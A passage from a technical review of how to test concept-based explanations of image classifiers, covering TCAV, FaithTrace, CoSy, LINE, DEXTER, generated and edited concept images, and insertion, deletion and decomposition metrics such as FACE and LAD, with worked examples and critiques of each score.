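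The method for fitting the separator can also change the result. The unstable "dots" score came from stochastic gradient descent, which learns from the images in random order. With logistic regression, Taparia and colleagues got a score of 0.00 in all five runs, so "dots", which had seemed to have a mild influence, now lowered the logit for every photograph. They used logistic regression for the rest of their work because it was stable. However, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution for a given set of images. If the five runs differed only in their random seed, their agreement shows that the fitting added no noise, but not that the result would hold for a new set of random images.

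### Getting the direction from the phrase

TCAV needs images of the concept, and a language model supplies only words. FaithTrace, by Yamauchi and colleagues, derives a direction from the phrase with the help of CLIP. It uses Text-To-Concept's linear map into CLIP's space, h(z) = Wz + b, where z is the classifier's feature vector. Let ĥ be h(z) scaled to length one, t̂ the phrase's text vector scaled to length one, and s = ĥ · t̂ their cosine similarity. The direction for the phrase is the gradient of s with respect to z:

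v_t = Wᵀ(t̂ − s ĥ) / ‖h(z)‖

The term in brackets is the part of the text vector that is perpendicular to the image's vector, in other words what the image would have to gain to match the phrase better. Multiplying by Wᵀ carries this difference back into the classifier's feature space. FaithTrace scales v_t to length one, giving v̂_t, and computes

D = ∇g_c(z) · v̂_t

Yamauchi and colleagues call D the *directional score*. The *influence score* is the change in the logit after a small step ε towards the phrase. This change is approximately εD, so ranking phrases by either score gives the same order. The *negative rate* is the share of explanations with D below zero, for which a small step towards the phrase lowers the class logit.

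They also measure the effect of larger steps with *influence curves*, which use a confidence q instead of the logit. To compute q, they subtract the highest rival logit from the class logit and apply a sigmoid function, which maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. For a step of length α, the insertion value is q(z + αv̂_t) − q(z) and the deletion value is q(z) − q(z − αv̂_t). They use six step lengths, from 1% to 32% of the length of z, each double the one before.

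The table gives the results for the top phrase of each method on ResNet-50, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The last two columns are sums over the six steps.

| How the phrase was chosen | Mean directional score | Negative rate | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the bank | −0.041 | 0.855 | −0.0002 | 0.0073 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 0.390 | −0.0001 | 0.0095 |
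| TEXTER | 0.031 | 0.254 | 0.0122 | 0.0258 |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.0373 | 0.0550 |

The random phrases come from the bank written for the predicted class, so they are a harder baseline than arbitrary words. Even so, FaithTrace selects phrases by D, so it was bound to lead in the first two columns. When the head is linear, a step of length α changes the class logit by exactly αD, so the influence curves largely repeat that result and add only the effect on rival classes.

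Comparing Text-To-Concept with TEXTER is more informative, since neither selects phrases by D. TEXTER does better on ResNet-50, but Text-To-Concept does better on DINO ViT-S/8, a self-supervised transformer. There, TEXTER's mean was −0.008 and its phrases scored negative 62.5% of the time, compared with 0.003 and 48.7% for Text-To-Concept.

The deletion values should also be compared with their random baseline. Random phrases have a negative mean directional score, so moving away from them should on average raise the class logit. Yet the confidence fell by a total of 0.0073, probably because the logits of rival classes rose more. A positive deletion value alone therefore does not show that a phrase supports the class. The changes are also small. Even for FaithTrace, the confidence fell by less than one percentage point per step on average.

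### What FaithTrace's score compares

For a linear head, the gradient of the class logit is the weight vector w_c, and the directional score becomes

D = (W w_c) · (t̂ − s ĥ) / ‖Wᵀ(t̂ − s ĥ)‖

W w_c is the class's weight vector mapped into CLIP's space, and it is the same for every photograph. A phrase can therefore score highly by resembling the class weights, and the photograph affects the score only through ĥ and s. If ĥ points in roughly the same direction as W w_c, fitting the photograph well even counts against a phrase, because a larger s makes the numerator smaller. Like TCAV, FaithTrace measures how adding more of the concept would affect the classifier's output.

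FaithTrace presents its phrases as explanations of single images, but they may largely describe the class. An evaluator can check this by using the same bank of phrases for several photographs of one class and counting how often the top phrase changes. Yamauchi and colleagues' banks would make the test hard to interpret, because some of their phrases come from the photograph being explained and so differ between photographs.

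This affects how to read the phrase "wetland habitat" for the jay mistaken for a heron. The wetlands in the heron training photographs suggest what the network associates with herons, but they don't show that wetland scenery in the jay photograph caused the error. Establishing that would require changing the background and running the classifier again.

### Evidence that does not reuse the score

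Yamauchi and colleagues report one experiment that doesn't use the influence score as its measure. They moved a photograph's features 100 units along v̂_t and synthesised an image whose features match the result. For "sandy-colored plumage" and "vibrant blue plumage", the images show the right colours and feather-like shapes, and for "perched on rock" they show rocky textures.

This is relevant evidence about what the directions mean, but the examples are few and were judged by eye. Each synthesis starts from the features of a photograph for which FaithTrace had chosen that phrase, so feathers might have appeared without any movement along the direction. A convincing version would include images for unrelated phrases and ask people who had not already seen the phrases to match each phrase to an image. The experiment also doesn't test whether the classifier relied on the feature in its original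 decision.

Yamauchi and colleagues also tested FaithTrace on 100 misclassified photographs per classifier. Its top phrase never had a negative score for four classifiers, and had one in 1% of cases for the fifth. These photographs are useful because a plausible description of the animal is then a wrong explanation of the classifier's label. However, they again judged the phrases by the directional score and the influence curves. They did not train a classifier on a cue they had planted, which would have provided a known answer.

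### Whether the direction means what the phrase says

Both methods assume that the direction stands for the named concept and nothing else. In TCAV, the separator can use any difference between the two sets of images. If the pictures for "stripes" mostly show striped animals in tall grass, v will combine stripes and grass. Suppose v = 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ is a pure stripes direction and u₂ is a pure grass direction, perpendicular to each other. If the class logit doesn't change along u₁ but rises at a rate of 2 along u₂, then S(x) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The evaluator would report that stripes have a strong effect on the class, even though the effect is due entirely to grass.

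Generated concept images carry a similar risk. If the concept images come from Stable Diffusion and the random images are photographs, the separator may partly learn to tell synthetic images from real ones. Generating the random images with the same model would remove that difference.

The first check Kim and colleagues suggest is the separator's accuracy on images it was not fitted to. In their tests, colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people became easier to separate towards the end of the network. Low accuracy means the layer has no clear linear direction for the concept, but high accuracy does not rule out the grass problem.

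An evaluator can also sort new images by their similarity to v and look at both ends of the list. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, so the direction evidently included something about business clothing. If pictures of empty grassland ranked near the top for "stripes", the concept set would need work.

A third option is to replace the random images with images of related concepts, which produces what Kim and colleagues call a relative concept activation vector. They used such vectors in many of their experiments. For example, the evaluator separates stripes from dots and mesh patterns, so that features common to all textures no longer help to tell them apart. A relative score only compares concepts, though, so it can show that stripes matter more than dots for "zebra" even if neither has much effect.

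FaithTrace avoids the problem of choosing images, but it needs the map W to be accurate. Yamauchi and colleagues cite Text-To-Concept's success at classifying images by their class names as evidence that such a map works. This supports using the map for broad categories, but a concept like "orange mottled plumage" requires finer distinctions. W is also trained only on photographs, while the score uses it to map movements towards text vectors.

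The map also limits which cues can receive credit. ResNet-50's final feature vector has 2,048 entries, while the CLIP encoder that FaithTrace uses produces 512, so every direction that Wᵀ can produce lies in a subspace of at most 512 dimensions. If the classifier relies on a feature outside that subspace, no phrase can represent it, however good the bank is. The evaluator can estimate how much is missed by projecting w_c onto the subspace and recording how much of its squared length remains. If only a third remained, phrases could not represent most of what determines the class logit.

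### Differences between layers, and the case for the method

A concept's score can vary considerably with layer depth. Using logistic regression, Taparia and colleagues scored "stripes" 0.67 at an early layer of GoogleNet and 1.00 at a later one. For "dots", the scores were 0.33 and 0.00. In ResNet-50, the score for "stripes" rose from 0.78 in the second-to-last block to 1.00 in the last.

These differences can be legitimate, because each layer represents the image differently. Kim and colleagues regard scores near the output as reflecting a more direct influence on the prediction. They found that texture mattered in earlier layers for "zebra", while the influence of a concept for race on "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the output. But an evaluator who tries ten layers and reports the highest score has made another selection, so it is better to fix the layer in advance or report the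 scores for all ten.

Wenkmann and Garreau list further weaknesses from earlier research. Directions for different concepts can be entangled, a direction can depend on where in the image the concept appears, and the result is sensitive to the choice of data. Researchers have responded with several modifications:

- Pattern-based vectors follow the direction that best correlates with the strength of the concept. An ordinary separator may tilt away from that direction to cancel out noise.
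- Adversarial concept vectors add small disturbances to the concept images during fitting, which makes the result more stable. A variant also pushes the concept and non-concept directions further apart.
- Concept activation regions and Concept Gradient replace the straight boundary with a curved one, for concepts that no single direction can capture.

These changes can give a more accurate or stable representation of the concept images. They don't test whether the images depict the phrase well, so the sorting check is still worth doing.

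The best support for TCAV comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues could check its scores against an approximate answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each picture, and varied how often the word matched the class. They then measured accuracy on pictures without captions to estimate how much each network relied on the image rather than the word. For cabs, both accuracy and the TCAV score of the image concept stayed high. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. The scores followed the networks' behaviour, but the test covered only four networks and two very different cues.

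Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, one type of aneurysm had a fairly high TCAV score, although doctors associate it with grade 2. The network often labelled grade 1 cases as grade 2, so the score was consistent with its errors, even though a doctor judging the concept by its plausibility would have rejected it.

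## Testing a concept with generated and edited images

An evaluator can also test a phrase by generating pictures of the concept, or editing the concept out of real photographs, and recording how the classifier's output changes. Unlike a small step along a direction, this test runs the whole network on an actual image. But the result depends on an image generator, which may draw the wrong thing or add things the phrase doesn't mention.

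### The CoSy procedure

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, introduced the version of the generated-image test that later researchers have used as a benchmark. They wanted to check phrases that describe a single neuron, meaning one unit in a layer of the network. The procedure has three steps:

1. A text-to-image model draws m images from the phrase.
2. The network processes these images and n natural control photographs, and the evaluator records the neuron's activation for each one. If the neuron has a separate value at each position in the image, the evaluator averages them.
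3. Two scores compare the generated images' activations, b₁ to b_m, with the controls' activations, a₁ to a_n.

The first score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Here it equals the share of control-generated pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation:

AUC = (number of pairs with a_i < b_j) / (n × m)

A value of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 means that every generated image beats every control. The second score is the mean activation difference (MAD), which divides the gap between the two averages by the controls' standard deviation s_a:

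MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / s_a

Suppose four control photographs give activations of 1, 1, 1 and 5, so that their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is also 2. With three generated images per phrase, some invented results would be:

| Phrase | Activations | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 6, 7, 8 | 12/12 = 1.00 | (7 − 2)/2 = 2.5 |
| Mud | 3, 4, 8 | 10/12 = 0.83 | (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5 |
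| Wet clay | 3, 4, 23 | 10/12 = 0.83 | (10 − 2)/2 = 4.0 |

"Stripes" has the highest AUC, but "wet clay" has the highest MAD because of a single image. AUC is unaffected by such outliers, but it ignores how far the phrase's activations exceed the controls'. If the "stripes" images had given 60, 70 and 80, their AUC would still be 1.00. It therefore makes sense to report both scores and to look at any image with an extreme activation. The AUC formula also counts ties as losses, so a neuron that outputs zero for every image would get an AUC of 0, although the phrase did no worse than the controls.

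### What the scores can distinguish

Kopf and colleagues first applied the test to output neurons, for which the correct phrase is the class name. They used 50 classes and four classifiers trained on ImageNet. Images generated from the correct class name had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 and average MADs of 6.5 to 13.1. Images generated from randomly chosen class names had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.49 and MADs close to zero. Since these images were also synthetic, the result suggests that a synthetic look alone does not activate an output neuron. But telling the correct class from a random one is easy, so the result doesn't show that the test could distinguish "striped coat" from "spotted coat".

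Kopf and colleagues then compared three methods of naming inner neurons, using 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96, depending on the network, while MILAN's were between 0.44 and 0.65. As they point out, INVERT selects its phrases by AUC, so this comparison may favour it. MILAN tends to return phrases such as "white areas" or "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw, so a low score can mean either that the phrase is wrong or that the generator failed to draw it.

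### Building the test into the search

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test to find phrases. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives a list of phrases with the activations they produced and proposes a new one. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) draws five pictures of the new phrase, and the neuron's mean activation on them is the phrase's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader phrase that covers the top three. For one neuron, the list began with class names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search ended with "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the winning phrases came from the language model and the rest from the starting vocabulary.

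The table gives averages over 100 neurons in each of six networks. DnD (Describe-and-Dissect) captions crops of highly activating photographs. A bug in its code affected its results on two of the networks.

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation with real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

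LINE has an advantage in the first two columns because it selects phrases by the neuron's response to SDXL images, and the benchmark also uses SDXL. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE's generator to FLUX.1, its benchmark scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

The last column uses photographs from a dataset instead of generated images. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, rates how well the phrase fits each photograph, and the column gives the correlation between those ratings and the neuron's activations. LINE still comes first, although DnD does better on both networks trained to recognise scenes. All the correlations are very low, so even a phrase with an AUC of 0.95 may explain very little of how a neuron's activations vary across ordinary photographs, though errors in SigLIP's ratings could be partly responsible for the low correlations.

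Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, applied a similar test to the image encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the encoder's internal values into 8,192 features. To name a feature, they fed the encoder a blank white image, added the feature's vector to those values, and prompted the language model to describe the image. They compared this method, called steering, with the usual one of prompting the model to describe the five photographs that most activate the feature, and with a combination of the two.

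One study scored each phrase by generating images of it with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and using random ImageNet photographs as controls. Steering alone had an AUC of 0.675 on Gemma 3 and 0.655 on InternVL3. Describing the top photographs, with heatmaps showing where the feature was active, gave 0.791 and 0.775, and combining the two methods gave 0.838 and 0.833.

The same experiments show how a wrong phrase can score well. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 features on which steering and the usual approach differed most in how well their phrases matched the image region where the feature was active. On InternVL3, in 125 of the 300 cases, steering named a background while the usual approach, which uses the top photographs with heatmaps, named an animal. In one example, the usual approach gave "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" while steering described only a dense cluster of branches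 with berries. If the feature responds to branches, the phrase about the bird would still get a high AUC, because any picture of a bird on a branch also contains the branch. This may partly explain why steering does worse on AUC, although many of its phrases are probably just less accurate.

### From a neuron to a class decision

Showing that a phrase activates a neuron does not establish that it changes the class decision, because the head may give that neuron little or negative weight for the class. The images also change the activations of other neurons, which may cancel or outweigh that neuron's effect.

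One way to close the gap is to measure how much each named neuron contributes to a prediction, as Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) do in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. For each neuron, they collect real images that activate it strongly, crop them to the relevant part, and average the crops' vectors from a model such as CLIP. They use real images because synthetic ones often differ from the training data. The neuron gets the label from a fixed list that is most similar to this average, or no label if the similarity is too low. A separate technique, Concept Relevance Propagation, then estimates each neuron's contribution to an individual prediction.

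This links the phrase to the decision through two estimates, the neuron's label and its contribution to the logit, and both have to be right. A neuron labelled "mud" might also respond to dry grass. It could then contribute to the "zebra" logit in a photograph with no mud, and the explanation would be wrong even though the contribution was estimated accurately.

The more direct option is to run the generated-image test on the class logit itself. The formulas stay the same, with the logit in place of the neuron's activation, but the evaluator has to change several other things:

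- The generated images must not show the class. The check on output neurons gave class names nearly perfect scores, but "zebra" explains nothing about "zebra". A prompt for "black and white striped fur" may well produce a zebra. The evaluator should remove such images, for the same reason that RLPO needs to stop its generator before it draws a tiger.
- The controls need to be closer to the concept. Almost any picture of grassland will probably have a higher zebra logit than pictures of teapots and lorries, so "dry grass" would beat a general set of photographs easily. Pictures of snow, sand and forest floor would be a fairer comparison.
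- The evaluator should also record the logits of rival classes, which may rise by more.

A low score on this version doesn't prove that the concept is irrelevant. Stripes on a shirt may not affect the zebra logit even if the same stripes on a horse-shaped animal could decide the label. Testing for such combinations requires images that change only the stripes and keep the rest of the animal.

### DEXTER: searching for images of a class, then describing them

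*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a class and searches for a text prompt whose generated images the classifier assigns to that class. The prompt has a fixed part and several blanks. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, fills the blanks, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the prompt, and the classifier returns the probability of the class. DEXTER computes gradients back through all three models but uses them to adjust only a short sequence of vectors placed before BERT's input.

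A second training signal pushes BERT towards the words that have worked best on average so far. The classifier recognised the class in 75% of the images with this signal, compared with 12% without it.

DEXTER then generates 50 images that score highly for the class. GPT-4o mini writes a caption for each, and a second call to the model turns the captions into a report on the cues the classifier uses. The second call receives only the captions, so it has no information about cues they leave out. It can also add plausible claims that aren't in the captions, so the report needs testing.

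The main test of faithfulness used 30 ImageNet classes and a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to its input. For each class, GPT-4o mini extracted up to five visual phrases from the report. Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images from the plain prompt "A picture of a [class]" and 100 from a prompt that added the phrases, then counted how often the classifier gave the right class. Average accuracy rose from 64.73% with the plain prompt to 81.06% with the added phrases, a gain of 16.33 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.43 to 25.24). Accuracy rose for 20 classes, fell for three and stayed the same for seven.

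Those seven were already at 100%, so the test couldn't have detected a useful phrase for them. The 21 classes with room to improve all did except "rifle", where adding people in dark clothing, among other things, lowered the share from 85% to 68%.

The gain may come from clearer prompts rather than from cues that the classifier relies on. The plain prompt for "hockey puck" was "A picture of a puck", and the classifier recognised none of the images. Adding "ice hockey gameplay" and "player confrontations" raised the share recognised to 79%, but the added words may simply have specified what kind of puck to draw. For "miniskirt", where the share rose by 81 points, the added phrase was "women wearing miniskirts", which repeats the class name. The comparison needs a third prompt with the same number of added phrases, which fit the class but do not come from the report. For "hockey puck", these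 could be "white ice" and "cheering crowd". Only a gain over that prompt would count in favour of DEXTER.

The search has a similar problem. In one run for the class "patio", it selected words including "tree", "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" before settling on "patio". That word is the best prompt for producing patios, but it explains nothing, so the whole explanation has to come from the captions.

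DEXTER's second test used classifiers with and without a known bias. Carnemolla and colleagues trained networks to tell faces aged 20 to 29 from faces aged 50 to 59. In one version of the training data, men were overrepresented among the younger faces and women among the older ones, while in the other both sexes were equally common. People who had been told about the bias rated how accurately each report described its presence or absence. The average rating was 4.0 out of 5.

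The ratings don't penalise extra claims very clearly. The report on the older age group in the biased classifier mentioned the predominance of women, but it also claimed biases towards youthful features and lighter skin, neither of which Carnemolla and colleagues had planted. The classifier may have learned these biases, or they may reflect the faces that Stable Diffusion tends to draw. Running the same generator without guidance from the classifier would help decide between these explanations, because any bias that still appeared could come from the generator.

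### How well synthetic concept images replace real ones

CoSy and methods that learn concept directions from generated images both assume that a generated image of "mud" affects the network in roughly the same way as a photograph of mud. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, tested this for 41 concepts, including "striped", "leather", "guitarist" and "grass". They had 50 to 120 real images of each concept and generated 200 more with each of Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1. They then learned one concept direction from the real images and one from each synthetic set, in the last two convolutional layers of four classifiers.

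The average cosine similarity between real and synthetic directions was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Similarity varied widely by concept. With Flux, it was 0.82 for "guitarist" but only 0.16 for "cast iron". Some of the difference between real and synthetic directions must come from having few real images, so the best comparison would be the similarity between directions computed from two separate real-image sets of the same size.

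Synthetic images were also less varied. The average CLIP similarity between pairs of images of the same concept was 0.74 for real images and 0.86 to 0.91 for synthetic ones. Directions learned from different sets of synthetic images therefore agree closely even when each set is small. An evaluator who checks only whether the direction is stable would conclude that the synthetic images are better, when they may just be near-copies of one typical picture.

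Astolfi and colleagues next computed how important each concept was for a related class, such as "dotted" for "dalmatian". They used Visual-TCAV, a variant of TCAV that measures the size of a concept's contribution and not just its sign. Replacing real concept images with synthetic ones moved the importance score up or down by 0.039 to 0.043 on average. Removing the concept from the class photographs had a smaller effect, lowering the score by 0.031 on average. Synthetic images might therefore be good enough to detect a strong effect, but the error they introduce could easily hide a weak one.

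### Editing real photographs

Editing lets the evaluator test a concept in its usual context. The evaluator asks an image-editing model to remove the mud from a photograph and leave everything else unchanged, then runs the classifier on both versions. The concept's effect is the class logit or probability for the original photograph minus the value for the edited one. Unlike masking, which leaves a hole or a blurred patch, the editing model fills the space with something realistic.

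Astolfi and colleagues used GPT-Image-1 to remove concepts from 50 photographs per class. Importance scores based on real concept images then fell by 0.031 on average, while scores based on synthetic ones fell by about half as much, 0.013 to 0.016. Most changes were close to zero for both kinds of score. For some of the concept and class pairs they tested, such as "asparagus" for "stone wall", the photographs probably contained little of the concept to remove.

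They also checked whether the editing had worked by comparing each drop in importance with the drop in the probability of the class, and found a rank correlation of 0.656. This supports the importance scores based on real images, but it doesn't prove that the editing removed only the concept. If it also damaged the animal or changed the lighting, both numbers could fall together. Some removals also come close to deleting the class itself, such as taking the "feline" out of a photograph of a leopard.

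Zaigrajew and colleagues used image editing to check LINE's phrases for individual neurons. Removing a volcano or a steam train from a photograph reduced the corresponding neuron's activation almost to zero. These were selected examples, and they acknowledge that the editing sometimes left the object in place or introduced visible flaws. When an edit had no effect, they couldn't always tell whether the phrase was wrong or the edit had failed.

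A control edit makes the result much easier to interpret. Suppose the probability of "zebra" is 0.90 for the original photograph, 0.70 after the editor removes the mud, and 0.85 after it instead removes a bush of similar size. Editing alone then accounts for about 0.05 of the drop after the mud is removed, and the other 0.15 or so is specific to the mud. That remaining drop could still be due to whatever replaced the mud, such as snow, so the evaluator should repeat the edit with several replacements, such as grass, sand and bare rock.

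The evaluator can also add a concept, for example by putting mud in photographs that have none, and record how much the logit rises. If the evaluator measures probability instead, clear photographs of zebras are a poor choice because the probability may already be close to 1. Photographs with a lower starting probability leave more room for an increase. Adding a concept can also reveal a cue that removal misses when another cue is enough on its own to support the classification.

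### Controls for errors of the generator

Generators usually draw an object in its typical surroundings, and prompts can make this worse. For objects, Astolfi and colleagues requested an image of the object "in action and in its natural setting". For textures, they requested a close-up that fills the frame, which leaves less room for a background. Kopf and colleagues found that close-up prompts worked well for ImageNet classes, while a general "photo of" prompt was better for scenes.

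To separate an object from its surroundings, the evaluator can generate all four combinations of the two. Take these invented zebra logits for the concept "mane":

| | With a mane | Without a mane |
|---|---|---|
| Grassy field | 6 | 5 |
| Plain background | 2 | 1 |

The mane adds 1 to the logit in either setting, and the field adds 4. An ordinary test that compared pictures of manes in fields with random photographs would attribute both effects to "mane".

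Rare and abstract concepts cause a different error, because the generator may be unable to depict them. Zaigrajew and colleagues give "weighted axis" as an example, and expect the same difficulty with medical and satellite images. To check for this error, the evaluator can show the pictures to people who haven't seen the phrase and ask what the pictures have in common. CLIP is less suitable for this check, because some generators use its text encoder and may share its mistakes. If the viewers can't name the concept, the evaluator should use real photographs or record the phrase as untested rather than unfaithful, because the generator failed to depict it.

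Finally, generated images can differ from the training data in lighting, sharpness or colours, and the network may respond to these differences. Kopf and colleagues compared synthetic and natural images of the same 50 classes and found slightly higher activations for the synthetic ones, though the two sets of activations overlapped widely. That is reassuring for output neurons and familiar objects, but an inner neuron could still respond to the smooth surfaces typical of generated images. As with concept directions, the remedy is control images from the same generator, here made with the same prompt template but unrelated phrases.

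## Removing concepts, adding them, and rebuilding the output from them

Editing a photograph tests one concept at a time, but an explanation usually ranks several. Insertion and deletion tests check the ranking by adding or removing concepts in order of claimed importance and recording the classifier's output after each step. A surrogate test predicts the classifier's output from the explanation, without changing the input, and measures the error.

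### What insertion and deletion measure

Deleting a concept tests whether the classifier's answer changes without it (necessity), and inserting the concept tests whether the classifier reaches that answer with little other information (sufficiency).

In pixel space, the evaluator finds the region that matches each concept and covers it with grey, a blur or a realistic fill. For insertion, the evaluator starts with a blank image and adds the regions back. In feature space, the evaluator first writes the feature vector as a sum of concept parts:

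z ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_r v_r

Here v_k is the direction for concept k, u_k is its strength in this image, and r is the number of concepts. Deleting a concept means setting its u_k to zero. Insertion starts with every u_k at zero and restores them one by one. The head then computes the logits from the altered sum. (FaithTrace's curves also move the features, but by a chosen distance along a single direction.)

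Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, give exact formulas for the feature-space version. Let A_k be the classifier's accuracy on images of the class after k steps:

Deletion score = [(A₀ − A₁) + (A₀ − A₂) + … + (A₀ − A_r)] / (r + 1)

Insertion score = area under the accuracy curve from 0 to r, divided by r

Higher is better for both scores, but neither can normally reach 1. With 25 concepts, the deletion score is only 25/26, or about 0.96, even if the first deletion changes the label of every image. The insertion score is 0.98 if the first insertion always restores the label. With ten concepts, these ceilings are 0.91 and 0.95. Both scores also depend only on the label, so a fall in the class probability from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't affect them.

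The deletion ceiling is lower still when there are few classes. With every concept removed, the head's output depends only on its constants b_c, so it gives every image the same label, which is correct for one class. For four classes of equal size, the ceiling is about 0.72. Bhusal and colleagues' own method scored only 0.635 on a four-class task with photographs of faces. They attribute the low score to simpler decisions with fewer classes, but the lower ceiling may be part of the reason.

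### When either of two cues is enough

As noted earlier, a removal test can miss two cues that are each enough on their own. Invented numbers for a zebra's stripes and mane show how insertion and the order of removal change the result:

| Stripes | Mane | Probability of "zebra" |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.95 |
| Removed | Present | 0.95 |
| Present | Removed | 0.95 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.05 |

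Deleting either cue alone doesn't change the probability, but inserting either one raises it from 0.05 to 0.95. Removing both in sequence attributes the whole drop of 0.90 to whichever cue is removed second, so the result depends on the order. If the classifier needed both cues, deleting either one would lower the probability, but inserting one at a time would not raise it.

One remedy is to remove concepts in pairs, although 25 concepts make 300 pairs. Another is to switch concepts on and off in random combinations and calculate how much of the variation in the output involves each one. Bhusal and colleagues rank concepts by this share, called the total Sobol index. In the example, if all four combinations are equally likely, the index is 2/3 for both stripes and mane. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both count the variation that stripes and mane produce jointly.

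### Why a mask cannot separate two phrases for the same region

Taparia and colleagues ran a pixel-space deletion test on RLPO's three zebra concepts. They used CLIPSeg, a segmentation model built on CLIP, to find the parts of a zebra photograph that matched the concept images, then gradually removed those parts. The area under the resulting curve was largest for "stripes", followed by "running" and then "mud", the same order as the TCAV scores. This supports their ranking if the curve plots the loss in the classifier's output. If it plots the remaining class score, a more important concept would have a smaller area.

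The region highlighted for "stripes" lies on the zebra, the one for "running" covers the trees behind it, and the one for "mud" covers grass and soil. Removing the stripes therefore removes parts of the animal, so a classifier that used only the animal's outline could give the same order. The regions may also differ in size, so each deletion needs a control that removes a random region of the same area.

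The same problem arises for any two phrases that describe the same region. In a photograph of a snake, "snake body" and "scaly texture" cover nearly the same pixels. The test uses a phrase only to draw the mask, so two phrases with the same mask must get the same score. A better segmentation model would only make the masks more alike. To distinguish the phrases, the evaluator has to change one property and keep the other, such as by giving the snake smooth skin without altering its shape.

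### Rebuilding the activations from named concepts

Feature-space tests first need a set of directions that add up to the features. Many methods find them with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of activations A as the product UWᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W. Each column of W is a direction, and the matching column of U gives its strength in each image. ICE and CRAFT, two widely used methods, both use NMF, and CRAFT also splits its concepts into smaller ones. The directions have no names, so a person has to label them by looking at example images.

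Neither method takes the head into account when it learns the directions. Bhusal and colleagues found that after CRAFT rebuilt the activations for photographs of trains, the classifier labelled only 40% of them correctly, although it had labelled all the originals correctly. Their own method, FACE, adds a penalty for changed predictions and minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q)

where p and q are the class probabilities from the original and rebuilt activations, KL is a standard measure of the difference between them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A known inequality limits how far p and q can differ for a given KL value. At FACE's average of 0.220 on ImageNet, the limit still allows about a third of the probability to move between classes.

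Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), the method of Akash and colleagues, attaches the names before it learns the directions. It works as follows:

1. A language model proposes 25 phrases for the class, as described earlier.
2. The system draws a small red circle on the photograph at each point of a grid, usually 7 × 7. CLIP scores how well each circled copy fits each phrase. This gives a map of where in the image the phrase applies.
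3. The maps form a matrix S with one row per image location and one column per phrase. LAD keeps S fixed and finds the non-negative W that minimises ½‖Ā − SWᵀ‖², where Ā contains the classifier's activations at the same locations. Each column of W becomes the feature direction for one phrase.
4. For a new photograph, LAD keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative strengths Ŝ that best rebuild the activations. CLIP plays no part in this step.

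Like ICE and CRAFT, LAD leaves the head out of the calculation. Akash and colleagues argue that a small error in the activations causes only a small error in the logits, because the head is linear. Bhusal and colleagues point out that the logit error also depends on the head's weights. For example, an error of length 0.1 along a weight vector of length 20 changes the logit by 2, which changes the class's odds against a rival by a factor of about seven. In LAD's main tests, however, the rebuilt activations gave the same label as the originals almost every time.

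### Reading the ImageNet scores

Akash and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class. The last two columns of the table convert the scores into approximate counts, assuming that the scores follow Bhusal and colleagues' formulas and that each image loses or regains its label only once.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Concepts needed to restore the label | Deletions the label survives |
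|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| LAD without the language maps | 0.942 | 0.507 | 2.0 | 11.8 |

LAD's lead over FACE on insertion amounts to about half a concept, and FACE's lead on deletion amounts to about one concept. The order also depends on the network. On deletion, FACE led for ResNeXt-50 (0.961 against 0.867), but LAD led for the small network MobileNetV3-Large (0.946 against 0.781).

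In the last row, the system learned the strengths from the data instead of taking them from CLIP, which makes it ordinary NMF. Deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507, and Akash and colleagues conclude that the language maps lead to directions that matter more to the classifier. There may be another explanation, because without the maps, two concepts are enough to restore the label, yet the label stays the same through about twelve deletions. NMF has probably spread the evidence over many overlapping directions, several of which are enough on their own, like the stripes and the mane. That would lower the deletion score even if the classifier used all of them.

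The deletion score also depends on the starting values of the calculation. When Bhusal and colleagues ran FACE on the ImageNet class "golf", the deletion score was 0.39 with random starting values and 0.92 with starting values derived from the data. This difference is larger than the one Akash and colleagues attribute to language.

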